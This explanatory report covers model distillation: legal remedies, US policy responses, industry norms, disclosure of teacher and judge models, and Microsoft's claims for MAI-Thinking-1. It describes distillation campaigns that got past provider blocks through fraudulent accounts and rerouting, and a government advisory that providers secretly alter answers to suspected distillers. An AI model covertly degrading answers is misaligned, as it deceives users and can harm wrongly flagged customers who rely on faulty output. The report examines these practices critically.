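Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The only exception is for third-party claims that one side has agreed to cover. A laboratory that had paid Anthropic $500 over the year would owe it at most $500 in damages, unless a court or arbitrator refused to apply the limit.

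OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives it more room to claim damages, and it can seek lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions. Liability is also capped at 12 months' fees, but the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, so a laboratory that read the ban and went ahead anyway could owe far more than it paid in fees. OpenAI would still have to show how much business it lost to the laboratory's assistant, which might be close to nothing if the laboratory is small.

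Both companies send most disputes to arbitration but can ask a court to order a customer to stop. They can also suspend the account, which costs them much less than a lawsuit. It is less clear whether a court order could apply to a model the customer has already trained. Irish law governs contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the answers there may differ.

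None of these remedies works well against a company that hides its identity. The seller would first have to prove who was behind the accounts, then enforce an award in a country where it might not do business.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Distillers use ordinary accounts and API keys, so a prosecutor would have to show how their access was unauthorised or went beyond what they were allowed.

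*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes this difficult. A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see the record even if his reason was improper. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that buys answers through its own account and uses them to train a competitor has misused information it was allowed to receive. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking terms of service is not generally enough for liability.

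Using false accounts may change the legal result. AI companies often cut off customers they suspect of distillation, and someone who returns under another name is evading a decision to keep them out. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get past the authentication on a state website open to the public and extract protected records.

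The comparison is imperfect because the defendants in *Cuomo* posed as real people to reach records that were closed to everyone else, while a distiller with an invented identity usually receives the same kind of answer as any paying customer. A court would therefore have to decide whether the law protects the seller's choice of customers as well as its restricted data. The case for a violation is strongest when the seller has banned a company or blocked its country, and the company has used false credentials or proxies to gain access anyway. It is much weaker when the company has only ignored a clause that the seller did not enforce with a technical barrier.

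Anthropic's description of the three campaigns it reported is close to the stronger version, since it says they used fraudulent accounts on a service it doesn't sell in China. The small laboratory would face little risk under this law because it used its own name and paid its bills. The risk would be greater if OpenAI closed its account and an employee opened another under a relative's name.

### Whether distillation is theft

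Sokhansanj argues from this analysis that distillation is not theft. The distiller takes neither the model's parameters nor its code, and if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limit. He wants the government to pursue fraudulent access and help companies share information about it. He opposes new property rights in model outputs because they would let a few companies control text they did not write. He also warns against using economic-espionage law to define distillation as trade-secret theft, because private companies could then rely on the same definition in lawsuits against ordinary competitors.

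The strongest opposing argument is about national security and doesn't depend on whether distillation is theft. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to preserve its lead in AI. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines those controls by giving foreign developers another way to close the gap. It adds that these developers could use the resulting abilities in military and surveillance systems, and that releasing the models openly would spread those abilities beyond any government's control. Private remedies are also weak, which supports this argument. A company in another country has little to lose from a contract claim worth a year's fees, so if anyone can deter it, the US government probably can.

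This is a good argument for punishing organised evasion by foreign companies, which Sokhansanj also supports, but a poor one for giving AI companies ownership of their models' answers, because a property right would apply equally to an American university with a paid account. The two sides disagree more about measures such as broad sanctions, which would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. Whether that harm is justified depends on how much of the accused companies' progress came from American models, which nobody has measured. Sokhansanj wants the government to study the question before acting, while Anthropic's argument implies that waiting is dangerous.

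### What Washington has done

By December 2026 the US government had accused Chinese developers several times, but distillation itself remained legal. In its investigation of 17 November, Reuters reported that distillation was legal.

The White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, a memorandum Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, coordinate their defences and develop best practices, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Next Web reports that it would also explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The memorandum can direct agencies' work but cannot make distillation a crime. Sokhansanj quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

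Congress has considered stronger measures. Members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) describes it as bipartisan. The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract models' abilities, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In July, Sokhansanj was still discussing the sanctions as a proposal. He expects them to be better at punishing distillation than stopping it, and thinks the government should weigh them against their effects on trade.

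The agencies' joint September advisory does not put the six companies it names on a sanctions list or make it illegal for an American business to use their models.

American companies may also hesitate to share details of suspicious accounts with competitors, because antitrust law restricts cooperation between them. An exemption covers information about cybersecurity threats, but when Sokhansanj wrote, Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026. He suggests official guidance or a new law to make clear that companies may cooperate against distillers.

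The most recent export measure came on 16 November, when the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia, according to AsiaOne. This could make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers with limited computing power like distillation because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly to train their own systems.

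Restrictions on the accused companies' models would affect more people than sanctions on the companies themselves. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that congressional oversight was already targeting American companies that build on Chinese models. He thinks legal risk and paperwork could end the use of nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, though he does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. American developers have no immediate substitute, and he estimates that new models would take more than six months to become widely used.

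Such rules could cover the small laboratory even if it had kept every promise it made. If its base model came from Alibaba, a restriction on models from accused companies would also apply to its assistant, although the laboratory had no part in whatever Alibaba did and no way to check.

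## What developers treat as acceptable

If the small laboratory breaks its contracts, the sellers will probably do nothing. Developers often train on the outputs of commercial models in ways the terms forbid, some of them openly, and sellers have seldom acted against anyone except large competitors and customers who hid their identity.

### What draws a response

Nobody objects when a company distils its own models. Anthropic called this routine in the same statement in which it made accusations against three Chinese companies. Developers accept distillation from open-weight teachers almost as readily when the licence allows it. Nvidia trains on the outputs of several Chinese models, and Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* reports that Thinking Machines Lab relied on Chinese models to start reinforcement learning for its own open-weight model.

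Universities and small open projects also use commercial teachers, and they usually say so. Interconnects notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. In early 2025, for example, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built s1 by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning traces. They named the teacher and published the data, and Google took no known action against them.

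Lambert recalls in Interconnects that open-source developers were once very worried about losing access to commercial APIs. He counts only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies. He doesn't name the company, but ByteDance, TikTok's owner, fits the description. The Verge reported in December 2023 that ByteDance had used OpenAI's API while developing its own language model, and OpenAI suspended the account. ByteDance said it had already removed GPT-generated data from its training set.

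Anthropic enforced its terms against OpenAI in August 2025 by cutting off the company's access to Claude. According to Wired, Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tools, and OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety tests. The dispute wasn't about distillation, but it suggests that Anthropic accepts some testing by competitors even though its terms could be read to forbid it.

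Musk defended xAI's conduct as normal, testifying in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Lambert thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

| Practice | Who has acknowledged it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling one's own models | Nvidia, DeepSeek, Microsoft | None |
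| Using an open-weight teacher as its licence allows | Nvidia, the Allen Institute (Ai2) | None from the teacher's developer |
| Using a commercial teacher for research or a small open model | Ai2, university researchers | Rarely any |
| Using a commercial teacher for a major competing model | xAI, in court | Occasionally a suspended account |
| Using false accounts to reach a teacher | Nobody | Bans and public accusations |

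Sellers seem to care more about a competitor's size and use of deception than about the breach of their terms itself. This benefits small laboratories but does not give them permission. A seller that has ignored a hundred similar projects can still close a small laboratory's account, and the laboratory may not be able to predict when it will be large enough to attract attention.

### Naming the teacher and the judge

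Developers who publish their training data usually name the models used to produce it. Ai2 disclosed that GPT-4.1 ranked answers for Olmo 3, and Nvidia disclosed that Kimi K3 wrote mathematics for its Nemotron models. Interconnects describes Nemotron as one of the only model families with open post-training data, so most companies' teacher models remain unknown.

Developers usually describe a data set's contents and licence on a data-set card, a page published with the data. On the card for its Tülu 3 preference data, Ai2 warns that the set includes outputs from other companies' models, which are subject to separate terms. Such a warning is more useful than an open licence alone because users can then look up those terms.

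Some developers avoid the problem by paying people to judge the answers. Nvidia did this for HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers published in 2024, partly because preference data distilled from proprietary models such as GPT-4 comes, according to its paper, with the providers' restrictions on commercial use. Nvidia released the set under a licence that allows commercial use. Models still wrote most of the answers, but according to the dataset card, none came from proprietary providers such as OpenAI. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, so the set still has some connection to a commercial model.

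A card should name the judge as well as the teacher because of preference leakage. If the small laboratory publishes its fifty thousand verdicts without saying that a Gemini model gave them, another developer might train a student on them and then ask Gemini to compare it with other students, unaware that Gemini had helped to train one of them. The card should also name the model that wrote each answer, with exact versions and dates, since a company may change the model behind an API without changing its name. The laboratory would also need to state how it obtained the outputs and which terms it accepted, to show whether it had permission.

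The EU's AI Act requires some of this disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the section on synthetic data, a provider must state whether it created AI-generated data for training, or had someone else create it, including through distillation. If so, it must identify any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and give some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

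A provider that completed the summary honestly would therefore answer the main question in many disputes over teachers. But the template has no separate entry for a judge, so a provider might leave out a model that only ranked answers. The section also doesn't cover text by other models that a provider happened to collect from the web, and it doesn't require a provider to show that it had permission to use the teacher. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The small laboratory probably wouldn't have to publish a summary, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

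### What Microsoft means by "without distillation"

Microsoft has made the lack of an outside teacher a selling point. When it announced its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, it said it hadn't distilled from other labs or relied on "unlicensed or opaque data", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft’s first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* (2026). In the version of the announcement updated on 12 August, Microsoft AI repeats the claim about distillation but no longer uses the word "unlicensed", and it calls its data sets "traceable" instead of "appropriately licensed".

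The claim about licences was the weaker of the two. Willison (2026) wondered whether these might be the first generally useful coding models not trained on an unlicensed copy of the web, then corrected himself after reading the technical report. Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after its first filters. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, but a page can allow crawling without its author having granted a licence.

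The claim about distillation is more accurate, particularly for the answers the model learned to write. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes starting reinforcement learning from a model that Microsoft had not trained on reasoning traces. Microsoft trained three specialists this way: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers. When a run failed or a better base model became available, Microsoft restarted training using its own models' earlier attempts, and found that about a million traces were enough to match the earlier model.

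This is distillation, but Microsoft owns both the teacher and the student, so the claim "without distillation from third-party models" still holds. Bouchard also points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that the claim is narrower than it sounds.

Microsoft is less certain about the pretraining text. It generated none of this text with language models, but says only that it made "an effort" to remove AI-written material from what it collected. It used a detector and manual checks to find and remove websites with a lot of AI-written text, so an AI-written page on a mostly human-written site could have stayed in. Code made up 55% of the training tokens, and Microsoft collected it from GitHub up to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The filters it describes for this code are meant for files that ordinary software tools generate automatically,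 not for code written by Claude or GPT.

Microsoft also used other companies' models to help choose the text. It used a small Qwen model to find documents with similar meanings so that it could remove repetition, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, to score web pages about programming. MAI-Thinking-1 did not train on text written by Qwen at this stage, but Qwen influenced what went into a set of about 233 billion tokens.

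The biggest uncertainty is in reinforcement learning, where Microsoft does not say whose language models wrote some of the problems and graded some of the attempts. It refers to them as "an LLM" or "AI judges". The models produced more than 150 simulated environments for practising tool use, with 130,000 tasks, and rewrote unclear descriptions of programming problems. AI judges scored safety, style and factual accuracy. Microsoft does say that people supplied all the preference data for its reward model.

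The factual questions come closest to ordinary distillation. Microsoft had a model with search access write a reference answer to each question in advance, and a judge rewarded MAI-Thinking-1 for agreeing with it. If the model that wrote the answers came from another company, MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reproduce the facts in that company's answers, although it never trained directly on their wording.

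If Microsoft used only its own models for all this, its claim holds even under a broad definition of distillation, except for Qwen's role in filtering. If it used GPT, the claim holds only if distillation means copying a teacher's answers. Anthropic wouldn't accept that narrower definition, since it counted DeepSeek's use of Claude for grading as distillation. Microsoft could settle the question by naming every outside model that wrote, filtered or graded its training data.

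ComplexDiscovery advises buyers to ask Microsoft to put its claims in the contract, along with a right to audit the training-data records. Buyers can't determine from Microsoft's test results what it gave up by doing without an outside teacher. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7%. Microsoft says it didn't train its model on that kind of task, which could explain much of the difference.

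### "Distillation attack"

Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" partly because people outside the field may come to associate distillation in general, a standard research method, with crime. He compares this with the argument over "open source" and "open weight", which ended with most people calling everything an open model and few knowing the difference.

AI companies can reply that they need a name for something more organised than a customer breaking the terms of service. The accused companies allegedly sent requests through resellers that hid who was asking, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Lambert's alternatives don't describe this very well. "Jailbreaking" means getting a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, but many of the prompts in these campaigns may have been ordinary requests for code. "Abuse" could refer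 to almost anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses "adversarial distillation", which at least allows that some distillation isn't adversarial.

But officials have already made the mistake Lambert fears. The NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge in their joint advisory that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", yet their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose licence allows anyone to distil it.

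Lambert also doubts that penalties would stop the Chinese companies. He points out that Chinese developers of image and video models already take risks with copyrighted material that no American company will. American academics and small companies would be more likely to obey a badly written rule, so most of the burden could fall on them. Congress can avoid this by basing any penalties on the conduct itself, such as using a false identity or getting around a block, which would also make it matter much less what the conduct is called.

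### Whether companies that copied the web can object

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, yet they trained those models on the work of people who never agreed to it. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that companies that crawled the web and called it fair use are poorly placed to complain when someone else queries their servers. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post from the intellectual-property blog IPKat, says Anthropic's complaint is markedly similar to those of authors and artists.

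In July 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed in Stratechery an American law to end the double standard. It would make explicit that collecting data to train models is fair use, and it would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, called the proposal interesting and the AI companies' position hypocritical.

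Thompson's argument is as much about competition with China as about fairness. He says American developers of open-weight models have to respect Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, so they fall behind Chinese developers who don't. The Americans then train on the Chinese models and end up "distilling the distillation". He also thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop, because it consists of asking a model questions, which would mean that the ban mainly restrains the companies that obey it.

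The AI companies' simplest reply is that their customers signed a contract, while most people who publish on the web have no agreement with the crawler. That difference helps the companies in court but doesn't make the arrangement fair, since those writers never had a chance to negotiate terms. The reply is more convincing from a company that lets websites opt out of crawling and respects their choice, because it can say that it asks for the same treatment it gives.

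A better reply is that companies will spend less on new models if competitors can copy the results cheaply. Thompson doubts that the leading companies have much to fear. They would still be months ahead, they can run their models more cheaply, and many customers stay with a product such as Claude Code once they have learned to use it. But he is describing a market where demand for computing power exceeds supply, so the leaders can charge high prices despite cheaper competition. Copying could hurt them more once computing power is plentiful.

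Thompson's law would also do little for authors, even though their complaint gives his argument its moral force. It would stop AI companies from forbidding distillation but give them legal protection for the data they have collected. Authors could no longer argue in court that training on their work isn't fair use, and they would get no payment in return.

The law might not help open developers as much as he expects either. A provider could still hide its model's reasoning, limit how much each customer buys or raise its prices. The law would also make it harder to keep American models' abilities out of China. If an American company trained an open-weight model on Claude's answers and released it, a Chinese company could download that model and train on its answers without opening an Anthropic account.

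The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic suggests a narrower principle. ComplexDiscovery explains that the court found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but storing pirated copies to train models was not. AI companies benefit from this distinction between how a developer obtains a text and what a model learns from it. If the same distinction applies to their own models' answers, it supports Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts but gives no moral grounds for complaining about the small laboratory, which paid for its answers under its own name.

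### Secretly altered answers

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that providers would not tell the suspects about the changes but would inform legitimate researchers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies meant this for requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious.

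The argument for secrecy is that a distiller who is openly refused learns which accounts the provider has discovered. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies' systems switch to another route as soon as one stops working. A company that doesn't notice that the answers have changed may spend weeks training on poor data. Anthropic had already said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

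The Next Web raises the objection that providers will sometimes suspect honest customers, who will then get poorer service without finding out. There could be many such customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 will flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, about 100 honest customers will still get altered answers.

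Some of the warning signs in the advisory also fit honest customers. The agencies tell providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A startup processing a backlog of documents or a researcher running a large benchmark could match both descriptions. The agencies also want providers to share information about suspicious activity, so if one company wrongly flags a customer, others could too.

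If a provider blocks a customer by mistake, the customer can complain or go elsewhere. If the provider secretly alters its answers instead, the customer may put faulty code into a product or rely on bad medical information, which can harm people who have never used the model.

Large distillers are better able than ordinary customers to detect countermeasures. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A company with thousands of accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the replies, or run the code it receives. An ordinary customer has one account and often asks because they don't know the answer.

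Altered answers may not harm the student much. In the OpenThoughts experiments, removing wrong answers from the training data gave no significant improvement, which suggests that a student can tolerate quite a few mistakes. Those were mistakes the teacher made naturally, and a provider could design more harmful ones, but these would also do more harm to any customer it had flagged by mistake. Javaheri and colleagues found that defences against distillation can easily fail once the student goes on to reinforcement learning.

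Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, questions whether it is wise to stop the Chinese companies from distilling stronger models. Lambert reports in Interconnects that Xu argues companies dependent on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so losing access to their teacher models could make them stronger competitors in the long run. This is speculative, and it would not help a company that is losing customers now to a copy of its model.

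Providers that want to stop distillation have safer methods than secretly altering answers. They can check the identity of heavy users, withhold reasoning traces from everyone, and openly suspend accounts while giving customers a way to appeal. They could also add a watermark that leaves the answers correct, then look for signs that a suspected student model was trained on them. This would pose much less risk to a wrongly suspected customer. A provider should secretly alter answers only when it has strong evidence of a false identity, because legitimate customers also pay for heavy use.
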